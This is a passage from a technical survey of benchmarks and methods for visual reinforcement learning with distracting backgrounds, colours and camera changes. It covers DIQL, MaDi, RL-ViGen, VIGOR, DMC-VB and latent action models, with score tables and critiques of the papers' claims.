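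All three distractions were on and moving. Dupuis and colleagues trained mainly at the easy difficulty of 0.1 and tested at five levels: clean, "very easy" (0.1 with the camera fixed), easy, medium and hard (0.3). The test videos were different from the training videos, and each agent had four runs. They summarise the scores with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, so that a few lucky or failed runs can't distort the summary.

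Over all five levels, DIQL scored about 30% higher than SAC trained on the distracted pictures alone. A version that used both clean and distracted pictures but only averaged the critic's errors over them did better than SAC in the clean environment and worse at every level of distraction. Dupuis and colleagues explain that clean pictures are much easier to learn from, so the network uses most of its capacity on them. The full DIQL objective corrected this but lost some performance in the clean environment.

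Agents generalized only to a limited extent to harder settings. An agent trained on "very easy" lost more than half of its score when tested on "easy", which adds only a camera that drifts by up to 9°. An agent trained on "easy" lost just under 40% on "medium", and one trained on "medium" lost about 30% on "hard", though from a lower starting score. Training with changing backgrounds and colours evidently does not prepare an agent for a moving camera, so a claim that an agent is "robust to distractions" needs to specify which ones.

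Dupuis and colleagues claim the best results to date on the easy and medium settings with all three dynamic distractions. Their experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they compare DIQL only with SAC and the averaging version, not with CoRe. They also report their scores as plotted, normalised values, which are hard to compare with the tables in other papers. DIQL's training also needs a clean copy of every distracted image. CoRe trains without these copies, and a robot in a real room wouldn't have them.

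### MaDi: training clean and masking the picture

Other researchers use the suite as a zero-shot test. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) trained agents for 500,000 steps in the clean environment and tested them at a difficulty of 0.1, with the camera, colours and videos all changing during the episode. They kept four of the original tasks but replaced Cheetah Run and Reacher Easy with Cartpole Balance and Walker Stand, so their averages can't be compared with those of Stone and colleagues.

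MaDi places a small masking network in front of the encoder. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the agent multiplies the pixel by that number, so values near 0 darken it. The network has three convolutional layers and adds about 0.2% to the number of parameters. It is trained alongside the critic, using only the critic's prediction error and no labels for where the body is.

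The reasoning for why this works has two parts. If the mask hides a leg, the critic can't predict the reward well, its error rises, and training uncovers the leg again. Random overlay changes the background pixels each time the agent revisits a stored moment, while the correct prediction stays the same, so darkening those pixels removes the variation and makes the prediction easier.

An experiment on video_hard supports the second half of this argument. Without overlay, adding the mask to SAC raised the average only from 175 to 183. With overlay, it raised the average from 481 to 664. The 481 is the score of SVEA, the method MaDi builds on, which trains the critic with strong augmentation and the actor on clean images.

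A longer preprint, *MaDi* (2023), contains the scores on the Distracting Control Suite. These are averages over the six tasks, with five runs each:

| Method | Clean | video_hard | Suite at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 642 | 175 | 195 |
| RAD | 816 | 187 | 216 |
| DrQ | 891 | 179 | 297 |
| SODA | 552 | 213 | 150 |
| SVEA | 875 | 481 | 363 |
| SGQN | 789 | 626 | 473 |
| MaDi | 865 | 664 | 459 |

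SGQN also uses masks, but it computes them from how strongly each pixel affects the critic, and it uses them to train the encoder rather than to hide parts of the image. On the suite it scored slightly higher than MaDi, but the difference was statistically significant on only one task, Finger Spin, where SGQN scored 386 and MaDi 211. SODA's scores may be unreliable. In this rerun it seems not to have learned Walker Stand at all, scoring 147 in the clean environment, whereas its original paper reports 960 under mild colour changes.

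Crop-trained DrQ scored 892 on Walker Walk in the clean environment, 111 on video_hard and 429 on the suite. On Walker Stand, the corresponding scores were 979, 361 and 727. The suite was easier than video_hard on both tasks, even though it adds colour and camera changes that video_hard lacks. This is probably because the suite leaves the walker's floor in place, which would fit the large losses from changing or removing the floor in the other benchmarks.

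On Cartpole Balance the order is reversed. MaDi scored 986 in the clean environment, 827 on video_hard and 377 on the suite. The camera changes may be the cause. If the camera rolls by 9°, an upright pole looks as if it is tipping over, and an agent that has only seen level images will push the cart to correct the tilt. A mask can't fix that, because the misleading pixels belong to the pole.

The preprint also compares augmentations for MaDi, and which one worked better depended on the benchmark. One of them, splice, uses thresholds for hue, saturation and brightness that the designer sets with some knowledge of the scene. On video_hard, MaDi averaged 751 with splice and 664 with overlay. On the Distracting Control Suite, it averaged 313 with splice and 459 with overlay.

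In preliminary experiments, Grooten and colleagues also trained agents directly on video backgrounds, and every algorithm they tried performed badly. They suspect that agents need some clean data before they can learn to handle distractions. DIQL fits that view because it gets a clean image at every step, but CoRe doesn't, since it learned with all three distractions from the start.

### How fast the distractions move

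The suite updates its distractions at every simulator step, but agents see only some of those steps. With an action repeat of 8, as in Cartpole Swingup, the video advances eight frames and the camera and colours change eight times between one picture and the next. Smooth distractions therefore look jerky to the agent, and the differences between stacked frames are harder to interpret. Dupuis and colleagues blame this for the poor scores of all their agents on Cartpole Swingup.

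*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), which introduced SVEA, raised the same concern and changed the suite so that the distractions update only every second step. In this modified suite, with agents trained in the clean environment, SVEA beat DrQ on every task and at every difficulty tested. Some later papers depart further from the original. For example, *TaskSense* (2026) draws an unrelated background frame at every step and leaves the camera and colours unchanged.

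The original results only partly support the concern about action repeat. At the easy level, SAC with RAD scored 360 on Cartpole Swingup with static distractions and 297 with dynamic ones, while its average over all tasks rose. QT-Opt with RAD did slightly better on Cartpole Swingup with dynamic distractions (467) than with static ones (446). With dynamic distractions, it kept 55% of its clean score there, a larger share than on any other task. Its largest drop from static to dynamic distractions, from 711 to 393, was on Finger Spin, where the action repeat is only 2.

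## RL-ViGen: visual changes tested beyond the DeepMind Control tasks

The benchmarks above mostly show an agent one simulated body in the middle of a simple scene. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the zero-shot test to robot arms, a robotic hand, a simulated car and an agent that navigates a building.

RL-ViGen argues that the suites built on DeepMind Control covered too few kinds of task and visual change. It also argues that many researchers treated the DMControl Generalization Benchmark as the standard, which encouraged algorithms that overfit to it. Published comparisons also mixed different base algorithms. For example, SVEA builds on SAC, while other methods build on DDPG, which uses a deterministic policy, so a gap between two scores may have nothing to do with robustness.

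The cart-and-pole, ball and cup, finger and reaching arm tasks in the older suites are not locomotion, so Yuan and colleagues overstate part of their criticism when they describe those suites as purely locomotion. Their point about variety is better supported, because some methods that do well when the body is in the centre of the image failed with a first-person view.

### Five families of tasks, five kinds of change

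| Family | Simulator | Tasks in the experiments | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | DeepMind Control with models of real robots | a four-legged Unitree robot stands or walks | from outside |
| Table-top manipulation | Robosuite | open a door, lift an object, fit a peg into a hole with two arms | from outside |
| Dexterous manipulation | Adroit | a robotic hand opens a door, hammers, or turns a pen | from outside |
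| Driving | CARLA | drive along a road | first person |
| Indoor navigation | Habitat | find the place shown in a photograph | first person |

The five kinds of change are:

- visual appearance, meaning new colours or a video background
- lighting, including its strength, its colour and moving shadows
- camera view, including position, angle and field of view
- scene structure, such as a different road layout
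- embodiment, where a different robot does the task

Changes to scene structure and embodiment are not distractions as the term is used in this report. Yuan and colleagues point out that such changes can also affect the available actions and how the environment responds to them, so a resulting drop in performance may have little to do with perception.

Every agent trains in one fixed scene before the zero-shot tests. Training lasts between 600,000 and two million frames, depending on the task, with five runs each. On Robosuite, each difficulty level has ten scenes, and each agent gets ten attempts at each.

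### The methods

All the methods run in one code base with the same training procedure. DrQ, its successor DrQ-v2 and CURL are designed to learn quickly from pixels. On Adroit, where DrQ and DrQ-v2 barely learn, the base is VRL3, a method designed for those tasks. The other four methods are meant to generalize. SVEA and SGQN appeared in the previous section, and these are the other two:

- PIE-G uses an encoder that has already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
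- SRM alters images by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and the high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. SRM replaces some of these waves with those of a random noise image, F(o′) = M·F(o) + (1 − M)·F(Z), where F is the Fourier transform, M a mask of zeros and ones, and Z the noise. The policy has to manage with whichever frequencies remain.

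### Who leads where

These are average returns on the Unitree robot (two tasks) and the robot arms (three tasks):

| Method | Unitree, easy | Unitree, hard | Arms, easy | Arms, medium | Arms, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 332 | 131 | 257 | 146 | 142 |
| PIE-G | 260 | 224 | 305 | 175 | 142 |
| SRM | 326 | 201 | 275 | 156 | 64 |
| SVEA | 343 | 202 | 242 | 144 | 75 |
| DrQ-v2 | 236 | 89 | 48 | 52 | 45 |
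| CURL | 253 | 80 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| DrQ | 204 | 53 | 59 | 58 | 55 |

The Unitree levels vary lighting and object colours. The easy arm scenes change the background, the medium ones add a moving light and a new arm colour, and the hard ones add a video background.

SVEA leads on the easy Unitree level but scores about half as much as PIE-G on the hard arm level. SRM comes second on the easy and medium arm levels, then drops to 64 once a video plays. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop to its static augmentation. SGQN falls from 332 to 131 on the Unitree robot, the largest drop among the four robust methods. It relies on finding the pixels that matter to the critic, and they suggest that it can no longer pick out the robot's outline in the hard scenes, where the robot's colour is close to that of its surroundings.

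DrQ-v2, CURL and DrQ score around 50 on the arms at every level. That is probably about what an arm earns without doing the task, which would mean these methods failed completely even at the easy level. If so, SRM's 64 and SVEA's 75 on the hard level are barely better than failure.

On the other three families, Yuan and colleagues report the results as charts and describe them as follows:

- **Indoor navigation:** PIE-G does best, which they attribute to the real photographs its encoder has seen. SGQN is ineffective, because there is no central body to separate from the background.
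- **Driving:** SRM does best. Rain, wet roads and darkness change the frequencies in the image a great deal, and SRM's training covers that kind of change. PIE-G does poorly in dark scenes, where there is little fine detail.
- **Robotic hand:** PIE-G leads, especially on the hard settings. VRL3 and CURL struggle.

DrQ also generalized somewhat in driving, though probably because it ignored the image. Yuan and colleagues observe that DrQ is prone to collapse, producing the same distribution of actions whatever the image shows. Such an agent is effectively open-loop, so a change of weather cannot hurt it. They did not test a blind agent, which would have shown how much of the driving score depends on the camera.

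No method handled a new road layout or a new robot well. Agents trained on highways had to drive through tunnels, roundabouts and narrow roads. According to the paper's main text, this test took place in heavy rain at sunset, but according to its appendix, the weather was the same as in training. If it did rain, the appearance changed along with the layout, so the poor scores cannot be blamed on the layout alone. In the robot test, agents trained on one model of robot arm had to control two others. Each action specified a change in the hand's position, so it meant the same thing on every arm.

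RL-ViGen concludes that no algorithm generalizes well across all tasks and all kinds of change, which fits these results. PIE-G comes closest, but it falls behind in driving and on the easy Unitree level. It also trains slowly, at about 20 frames per second on Walker Walk compared with 75 for DrQ-v2. Faster learning did not bring better generalization, since DrQ-v2 and CURL often learned fastest but did poorly in new scenes. RL-ViGen did not test any of these agents on physical robots.

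*Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (Wang, Ze and colleagues, 2023) later improved on PIE-G by using a general-purpose segmentation model to cut out the relevant objects before the image reaches the agent. For each task, a person supplies one masked training image and marks three points on each object. The method scored 29% higher than PIE-G on the hard video test with the robotic hand, and 44% higher on video_hard in the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Two of its developers had also worked on RL-ViGen.

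### When the camera moves

RL-ViGen's camera test uses the robotic hand and changes the camera's position, orientation and field of view at the same time. At the easy level, the position shifts by up to 0.03 units along each axis, the orientation by up to about 7 degrees and the field of view by up to 5 degrees. At the hard level, the limits are 0.07 units for position, about 18 degrees for orientation and 10 degrees for field of view.

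At the easy level, PIE-G and SGQN did best and the other methods kept some of their performance, which Yuan and colleagues credit to the random shifts used in training. At the hard level, nearly every method except SGQN lost its ability to generalize, including SVEA and SRM, which train on strongly altered images. Yuan and colleagues think SGQN's attention to the relevant pixels helps it better capture the shape and relative position of objects.

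*MoVie* (2023) gives a more detailed comparison on two Control Suite tasks, with either a new camera position or a shaking camera. The MoVie method adapts to the new view during testing, so it is not zero-shot.

| Test | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | SGQN | PIE-G | MoVie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, new view | 857 | 744 | 776 | 834 | 962 |
| Task A, shaking | 639 | 502 | 943 | 870 | 951 |
| Task B, new view | 519 | 312 | 384 | 680 | 892 |
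| Task B, shaking | 39 | 102 | 169 | 552 | 284 |

SVEA scored lower than DrQ-v2 in three of the four tests, even though DrQ-v2's only augmentation is small random shifts. The augmentation that helps SVEA handle changed colours and video backgrounds did not help here and may have lowered its scores. PIE-G beat DrQ-v2 in three tests and came close in the other, perhaps because the photographs it learned from show objects from many angles. MoVie's 284 in the last row has a standard deviation of 474, so its runs varied widely.

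SVEA's scores are consistent with the colour jitter result on the remastered Walker Walk. Random overlay, random convolution and frequency masking, like colour jitter, leave every object in the same place in the image. Random shifts move objects by only a few pixels and cannot imitate a change of camera angle.

### VIGOR and the seven kinds of distraction

*VIGOR* uses RL-ViGen's protocol with a finer division of the distractions. Each of six Control Suite tasks meets seven kinds of change at two levels, which makes 14 test settings per task:

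| Kind | What changes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | the body's colour | narrower range | wider range |
| Background colour | the colour of the floor or sky | narrower range | wider range |
| Background video | a natural video plays behind the body | sky only | everything except the body |
| Camera position | the point the camera follows moves by a random offset | up to 0.08 per axis | up to 0.15 per axis |
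| Light position | where the light shines from | angle around the body averages 30° | averages 60° |
| Light colour | the colour of the light | narrower range | wider range |
| Moving light | the light circles the body | 0.9° per step | 1.8° per step |

The light position levels hardly differ, because the standard deviation of the angles, about 57 degrees, is nearly twice the gap between the two averages. The camera distraction is also milder than in RL-ViGen's test with the hand, because the camera shifts without turning.

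On Robosuite, RL-ViGen combines the kinds of visual change in the three levels described above for the arms, which *VIGOR* calls easy, hard and extreme. These scenes build on code from *SECANT* (2021).

VIGOR is built on TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a world model. At every step TD-MPC2 encodes the image, imagines several futures a few steps ahead and picks the action that leads to the best one. A distraction distorts the encoding, and each imagined step then starts from the error of the one before. To counter this, VIGOR gives half of the images in each training batch only a small random shift, and adds random overlay to the other half. From either kind of image, the model has to predict the encoding of the next image with only the small shift:

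L = ‖d(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

Here z_t is the encoding of the possibly altered image, a_t the action, d the learned dynamics and z_{t+1} the target. The model repeats this prediction over three steps. A second loss, adapted from SODA, pulls together the encodings of the shifted and blended versions of the same image.

In an experiment on two tasks from each benchmark, using TD-MPC2's ordinary prediction loss gave 89% of full VIGOR's return on the Control Suite and 46% on Robosuite. Removing only the second loss gave 93% and 88% of it, respectively.

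### The scores

Each score below is a mean over all tasks, kinds of change and levels, from ten runs. SimGRL trains with a version of random overlay. DreamerV3 is a successor to Dreamer.

| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| VIGOR built on DreamerV3 | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SimGRL | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
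| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| Dr. G | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |

VIGOR and TD-MPC2 learn at nearly the same speed in the clean scene, so VIGOR's gains over TD-MPC2 of 179 points on the Control Suite and 92 on Robosuite must come mostly from handling the distractions better.

VIGOR's lead over the strongest rival is less impressive. It beats SRM by 3.4% on the Control Suite, and by only 0.3 points on Cartpole Swingup (746.0 against 745.7). On Robosuite it leads by 43.6% by the mean but by 16% by the interquartile mean (58.7 against 50.5), where the confidence intervals overlap. A few very good results seem to account for much of the difference. On door opening, for instance, VIGOR averages 144 with a standard deviation of 202.

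The Robosuite means also make most agents look better than they are. TD-MPC2 scores 157 on fitting the peg and about 1 on opening the door, lifting the cube and assembling the nut, so nearly all of its mean comes from the peg task. SimGRL's scores follow a similar pattern. An arm can apparently earn well over 100 on the peg task without being very useful. VIGOR's peg score of 333 is clearly better, but it scores only 35 on lifting and 16 on nut assembly. In 2021, every method except SECANT's own had already failed at nut assembly on the two harder levels.

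Dr. G does worse here than its own paper suggests. Ha and colleagues reported that it beat the other models on every Robosuite task except nut assembly. In *VIGOR*'s comparison, run with Dr. G's official code, Dr. G scored 13 on door opening and SVEA scored 76. The task sets and training budgets differ, so the disagreement doesn't show that either result is wrong.

### What remains hard

Three of the seven kinds concern lighting, which lowered the agents' scores relatively little on the remastered Walker Walk. The average over all seven therefore understates the damage from the worst ones. TD-MPC2's normalised score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls to about 0.32 with hard background colours and with hard light colours, and to about 0.05 with hard background video. A strongly coloured light evidently does much more damage than one might expect from a lighting change, probably because it recolours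 the whole scene.

VIGOR is first or close to first on every kind of visual change except background video. SimGRL, which mixes background images into its training, does best on the hard version of background video, at about 0.79. *VIGOR* claims that the method's robustness does not depend on the choice of augmentation, because versions with random convolution or frequency masking also generalized well on three tasks. But in the more detailed results, the random-convolution version does well on colours and drops sharply on background video. The claim therefore holds on average but not for each kind of change, and SODA showed the same dependence on matching images.

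On Robosuite, VIGOR's return over two tasks falls from 332 at the easy level to 237 at the hard level and 146 at the extreme level. The version built on DreamerV3 holds up better at the two harder levels, although it scores lower in the clean scene.

Every method failed under camera rotation. *VIGOR* tested camera changes separately from the seven kinds of visual change. It turned and tilted the camera and moved it nearer or farther, either fixing the new view for the episode or letting it drift. The settings use the Distracting Control Suite's scale, at difficulties of 0.3 and 0.8, so the "easy" level equals that suite's hard preset. The easy level allows angles of up to 27 degrees, and the hard level allows 72. From 72 degrees to the side, a walker's stride looks about 70% shorter. In Cartpole Swingup, the cart sometimes leaves the picture at the hard level. Some of the loss at that level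 must therefore come from missing information. From 27 degrees to the side, the stride looks only 11% shorter, so the sharp drops there are more likely failures of perception.

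## DMC-VB: learning from recorded data with distractors in view

Agents in the earlier benchmarks learned by acting in a simulator, apart from some pre-training on videos. In DMC-VB (DeepMind Control Vision Benchmark), agents instead learn from recordings of other controllers, and these recordings already include the distractors.

There are two common ways to learn from such recordings. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards and tries to find better actions than the recorded ones, without gathering new experience. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for this second approach, presents offline reinforcement learning as a bridge between reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

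An agent that learns by acting can discover that it misread an image when it falls over and earns less reward, but an agent that learns from recordings never gets this correction. It also sees only the distractors in the recordings. If one background appears mostly in episodes where the body runs fast, the data doesn't show that background and speed are unrelated. At test time, a small misreading can also put the body in a posture that isn't in the recordings, after which errors build up. Recordings of an expert do have an advantage, because each action consists of several numbers that depend directly on the body's posture, and so gives the encoder far more information per image than a reward does.

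### What the dataset contains

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) contains recorded data from three locomotion tasks (Walker Walk, Cheetah Run and Humanoid Walk) and from seven mazes in which a four-legged "ant" has to reach a green sphere. The mazes range from an empty room to layouts with several obstacles.

They trained a controller on state measurements, saved versions of it during training, and used these to make recordings of different quality. The last three columns give the average return of the recorded episodes.

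| Level | Controller | Walker Walk | Cheetah Run | Humanoid Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | first version to reach 95% of the final return | 958 | 891 | 766 |
| Medium | version that reached 50% | 514 | 455 | 410 |
| Mixed | eight versions between 0 and 50% | 178 | 284 | 140 |
| Random | random actions | 40 | 7 | 1 |

Ortiz and colleagues stopped training the expert at 95% because its behaviour became less varied with further training. The controllers did not use the images, so the distractors could not affect their actions.

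Each dataset contains one million steps, or about 2,000 locomotion episodes, with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The locomotion recordings come in three versions. One has no distractors, and the other two change the body colour. The static version also has a background image and a displaced camera, while the dynamic version has a background video and a moving camera. The code for these changes comes from the Distracting Control Suite, but the backgrounds are computer-generated scenes of falling objects instead of DAVIS clips. In the mazes, the textures and colours of the floors and walls vary.

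The earlier dataset D4RL contains states but no images. The closest predecessor to DMC-VB is V-D4RL, from *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), which uses the same three locomotion tasks. According to Ortiz and colleagues, V-D4RL has no states, only 100,000 steps per dataset, and published recordings for just a small fraction of the combinations of body, controller and distractor. DMC-VB stores the state with every image, so researchers can train one policy on images and another on states from the same recordings. The difference between their returns, which Ortiz and colleagues call the representation gap, measures how much performance is lost by using images instead of states.

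### From images and from the true state

The first of DMC-VB's three benchmarks measures this gap. Each agent trains on a full dataset and then acts in the simulator, with distractors of the same type that it has not seen before. The table gives the returns for behavioural cloning:

| Task and recordings | State | Images, clean | Images, static | Images, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk, expert | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
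| Cheetah Run, expert | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid Walk, expert | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |
| Walker Walk, medium | 539 | 529 | 513 | 524 |
| Cheetah Run, medium | 460 | 460 | 454 | 417 |
| Humanoid Walk, medium | 416 | 406 | 288 | 238 |

With expert recordings and dynamic distractors, the policy trained on images has a return 5% lower than the policy trained on states on Walker Walk, 63% lower on Cheetah Run and 89% lower on Humanoid Walk. Without distractors, the gap is minimal for the walker and the cheetah but already 25% for the humanoid, although Ortiz and colleagues describe the gap without distractors as minimal.

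The walker's score of 913 is far higher than in the Distracting Control Suite, where the best agent on average scored 109 on Walker Walk at the easy dynamic level. The comparison is rough because the backgrounds and the amount of data differ, but it suggests that expert actions can teach an encoder to ignore distractors on an easy task.

These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Ortiz and colleagues tested each agent every 20,000 training steps and reported the best result. The standard errors measure variation across the 30 test episodes, not across repeated training runs.

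With dynamic distractors, agents trained on medium recordings beat those trained on expert recordings on Cheetah Run (417 against 329) and Humanoid Walk (238 against 82). Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the medium recordings covering more situations, which makes the agent less likely to reach an unfamiliar one. The recorded returns on Humanoid Walk fit this explanation. The worst medium episode earned 10 and the worst expert episode earned 651, so the medium recordings include failures that the expert recordings lack. Slower movement may also be easier to copy when the agent partly misreads the image. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

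### Does pretraining the encoder help?

The same benchmark tests whether it helps to train the encoder separately before the policy. In these experiments the encoder first learns from the recordings with its own objective. It then stays frozen while cloning trains the layers that choose the action. Ortiz and colleagues compared these objectives:

- Inverse dynamics predicts the action between two observations, as PAD does.
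- State prediction outputs the recorded state.
- An autoencoder reconstructs the image.
- Latent forward dynamics predicts the encoding of the next image from the current image and the action.

They also tried DINO, an encoder that had already learned from ordinary photographs, and TD3-BC, an offline reinforcement-learning method without pretraining. These are the returns with expert recordings and dynamic distractors:

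| Method | Walker Walk | Cheetah Run | Humanoid Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no pretraining | 913 | 329 | 82 |
| TD3-BC, no pretraining | 881 | 288 | 29 |
| Inverse dynamics | 883 | 250 | 61 |
| State prediction | 886 | 326 | 45 |
| Autoencoder | 294 | 228 | 13 |
| DINO | 33 | 120 | 9 |
| Latent forward dynamics | 33 | 13 | 2 |

No form of pretraining beat plain cloning here. The set-up makes this less surprising than Ortiz and colleagues suggest. Except for DINO, the pretraining used the same recordings as the cloning, and cloning already trains the encoder to predict the expert's action, which is what the policy has to do. DINO was pretrained on outside data, but it received the small simulator image padded to 224 by 224 pixels, so the picture filled only about 8% of its input.

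Latent forward dynamics scored 59 on Walker Walk even with clean images, barely more than random actions would, so distractors cannot explain its failure. Ortiz and colleagues tested simple variants of these methods, so better-tuned versions might still help.

DMC-VB tests what the encoders had learned by freezing each one and training one network to recover the image from its output and another to recover the state. The encoders from cloning and inverse dynamics gave poor images but accurate states. They had discarded the falling objects and the body's colour. The autoencoder's output gave the best images, but the state was harder to recover from it. These results agree with the returns and show directly that the better encoders filter out the distractors.

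In the mazes, too, plain cloning did best and pretraining only lowered the scores. The maze reward is the negative distance to the goal, divided by the longest distance in the maze. Agents using latent forward dynamics often earned a reasonable reward without reaching the goal, so Ortiz and colleagues also report how often each agent reached it.

Offline reinforcement learning should have its best chance of beating cloning when the recordings are poor, because it can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. On the mixed recordings without distractors, TD3-BC scored 233 on Walker Walk and cloning scored 202, a difference within the standard errors. On Cheetah Run, TD3-BC scored 1 and cloning scored 126. Offline methods also did poorly on V-D4RL, even without distractors. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that cloning generally beat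 CQL, a standard offline method, in those tests.

### Pretraining when expert recordings are scarce

Expert demonstrations are often expensive, while recordings of mediocre behaviour are easier to get. The second benchmark gives the agent only 20 expert episodes, 1% of the expert dataset, together with the full mixed dataset. Ortiz and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- cloning the 20 expert episodes alone
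- cloning the expert and mixed recordings together
- pretraining the encoder on the mixed recordings, by cloning or inverse dynamics, then freezing it and training the rest of the policy on the 20 expert episodes

Pretraining did best, and its advantage was larger with distractors. Cloning all the data together did worse than cloning the expert episodes alone. The paper reports its results in charts, with each return shown as a share of what cloning achieves with all the expert data and no distractors.

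The drop is understandable, because the mixed recordings outnumber the expert ones by about 100 to 1 and cloning imitates all the actions in its training data. With pretraining, the encoder learns from the mediocre episodes how to represent images, and the policy learns from the expert ones how to act. This does not contradict the earlier result, since here the pretraining adds data that the final policy cannot safely imitate.

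In the third benchmark, the ant's goal is not shown in the image. The agent has ten expert episodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal, plus a million steps of an expert walking to random goals, also hidden. Pretraining on the larger set again helped. Pretraining with behavioural cloning worked better than pretraining with inverse dynamics, although earlier research had found the opposite for hidden goals.

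When Ortiz and colleagues shrank the expert datasets, behaviour cloning without pretraining also lost much of its return on the harder tasks and with distractors. They take this as evidence that V-D4RL's 100,000 steps are too few.

### Recording every moment twice

DMC-VB links each image to the state behind it. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, link each distracted image to a clean image of the same moment. Their experts act on state measurements, and the simulator renders every state twice, once clean and once with a DAVIS video in the background. In the notation used earlier, where φ₀ is the default picture and d the distractor, the two datasets are

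clean: φ₀(s_t), a_t

distracted: φ(s_t, d_t), a_t

The states s_t and the actions a_t are identical. If a method learns worse from the second dataset, the images must be the cause.

If the clean and distracted sets were collected separately, they would contain different episodes, with different starting positions and actions. Chance differences mostly average out over thousands of episodes, but they matter more when a method learns from a handful of labelled ones. Systematic differences do not average out. For example, an expert that watched the distracted images would act worse, and a method trained on its recordings would score lower even if it handled the distractors perfectly. DIQL also rendered each state twice, but it used the pairs to train the critic, whereas DMC-VB uses them for a controlled comparison.

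It is unclear whether the camera differs between the paired renderings. On the Control Suite tasks, Fechner and colleagues list a moving camera among the distractors, along with videos and changing colours at the Distracting Control Suite's easy setting. But they also write that both renderings share the camera's position. If so, the pairs isolate the effect of the background and colours, but not of the camera.

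### Learning actions from unlabelled video

Fechner and colleagues built the pairs to study latent action models, which learn from video that does not show which actions the agent took. Most video on the internet is of this kind. The usual procedure, from a method called LAPO, has three stages:

1. An inverse model looks at two successive images and produces a short list of numbers, z, called the latent action. A forward model gets the earlier image and z and has to predict the later image. The two train together to reduce the prediction error ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖².
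2. A policy learns to predict z from the current image, on all the video.
3. A small network learns to translate z into real actions, from a few recordings that include them.

The forward model already has the earlier image, so z has to encode what changed. When only the robot moves, the change mostly reflects its action. When a video plays in the background, most of the changing pixels belong to the video, so z has to encode the video's changes too.

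Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how distractors affect latent action learning. They needed recordings from which cloning could match the expert when given every action label, because otherwise a low score could come from the difficulty of the images instead of from bad latent actions. They judged that cloning could not yet do this on DMC-VB, so they recorded 5,000 episodes for each of four tasks, with 60 DAVIS videos as backgrounds and mild camera and colour changes.

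With distractors, LAPO did worse than cloning the few labelled episodes. With an improved version, LAOM, a linear predictor recovered the true actions from z with one-eighth of the error, but the agent's return at most doubled. Return rose much more when the labelled episodes were also used while learning the latent actions. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, the agent then reached 44% of the return from cloning with all the labels.

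In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for labels at that stage by first splitting each video into separate objects, called slots. On the four Control Suite tasks with background videos, LAPO's average score was 0.35 without distractors and 0.13 with them, where 1 is the score of cloning with all the labels. Learning from slots raised the score with distractors to 0.24, recovering half of the loss.

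### Counting only the pixels of the body

Fechner and colleagues left LAPO's stages in place and changed what the forward model has to get right. Their method, MaskLAM, counts prediction errors only on the pixels of the body:

L = ‖M · (ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1})‖² / |M|

The mask M is 1 on the body and 0 elsewhere, and |M| is the number of body pixels. Background errors no longer affect training, so encoding the video in z doesn't help. The inverse and forward models still see the whole image, with the mask as an extra input. The masks come from the simulator or from SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model that needs only a box around the body in the first frame.

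The next table shows averages over Cheetah Run, Walker Run, Hopper Hop and Humanoid Walk. The error measures how poorly a linear predictor recovers the real actions from z, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average action. Returns are given as a fraction of the expert's return. The test videos never appear in training.

| Method | Error, clean | Error, distracted | Return, clean | Return, distracted |
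|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 24% | 8% |
| LAPO with slots | 0.35 | 0.66 | 13% | 5% |
| MaskLAM, SAM masks | 0.21 | 0.23 | 49% | 36% |
| MaskLAM, exact masks | 0.20 | 0.21 | 51% | 38% |
| LAOM with action labels | 0.21 | 0.22 | 61% | 57% |

LAPO's error rises from 0.30 to 0.51 when distractors are added to identical behaviour, so the distracted images alone make its latent actions worse. With exact masks, MaskLAM's error hardly changes, but its return falls from 51% to 38% of the expert's. Most of this drop must therefore arise after the latent actions have been learned, probably in the policy, which has to act from distracted images without a mask.

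Fechner and colleagues conclude that MaskLAM closes the gap to LAOM with labels, but on these four tasks it does so only in error. In return, LAOM leads by 57% to 38%. They suggest that latent actions learned with real labels work better when the policy drifts into unfamiliar situations. Results on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with videos as the only distractor, support their conclusion better. There, MaskLAM with exact masks reached 84% of the expert's success rate, LAOM with labels 78% and LAPO 64%.

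The slots did worse than plain LAPO on the Control Suite tasks, which conflicts with Klepach and colleagues' result. Fechner and colleagues traced the problem to the method's use of one fixed slot per task. In some runs the cheetah moved between slots from one sample to another, so the chosen slot was sometimes empty.

Humanoid Walk distorts the averages. On that task, MaskLAM with exact masks reached 7.6% of the expert's return with distractors and 0.2% without them, and even LAOM with labels stayed below 5% in both settings. None of these agents can really walk, so the difference does not show that distractors help. On Cheetah Run, where the methods learn, adding distractors cut LAPO's return from 68% to 21% of the expert's and MaskLAM's from 94% to 76%.

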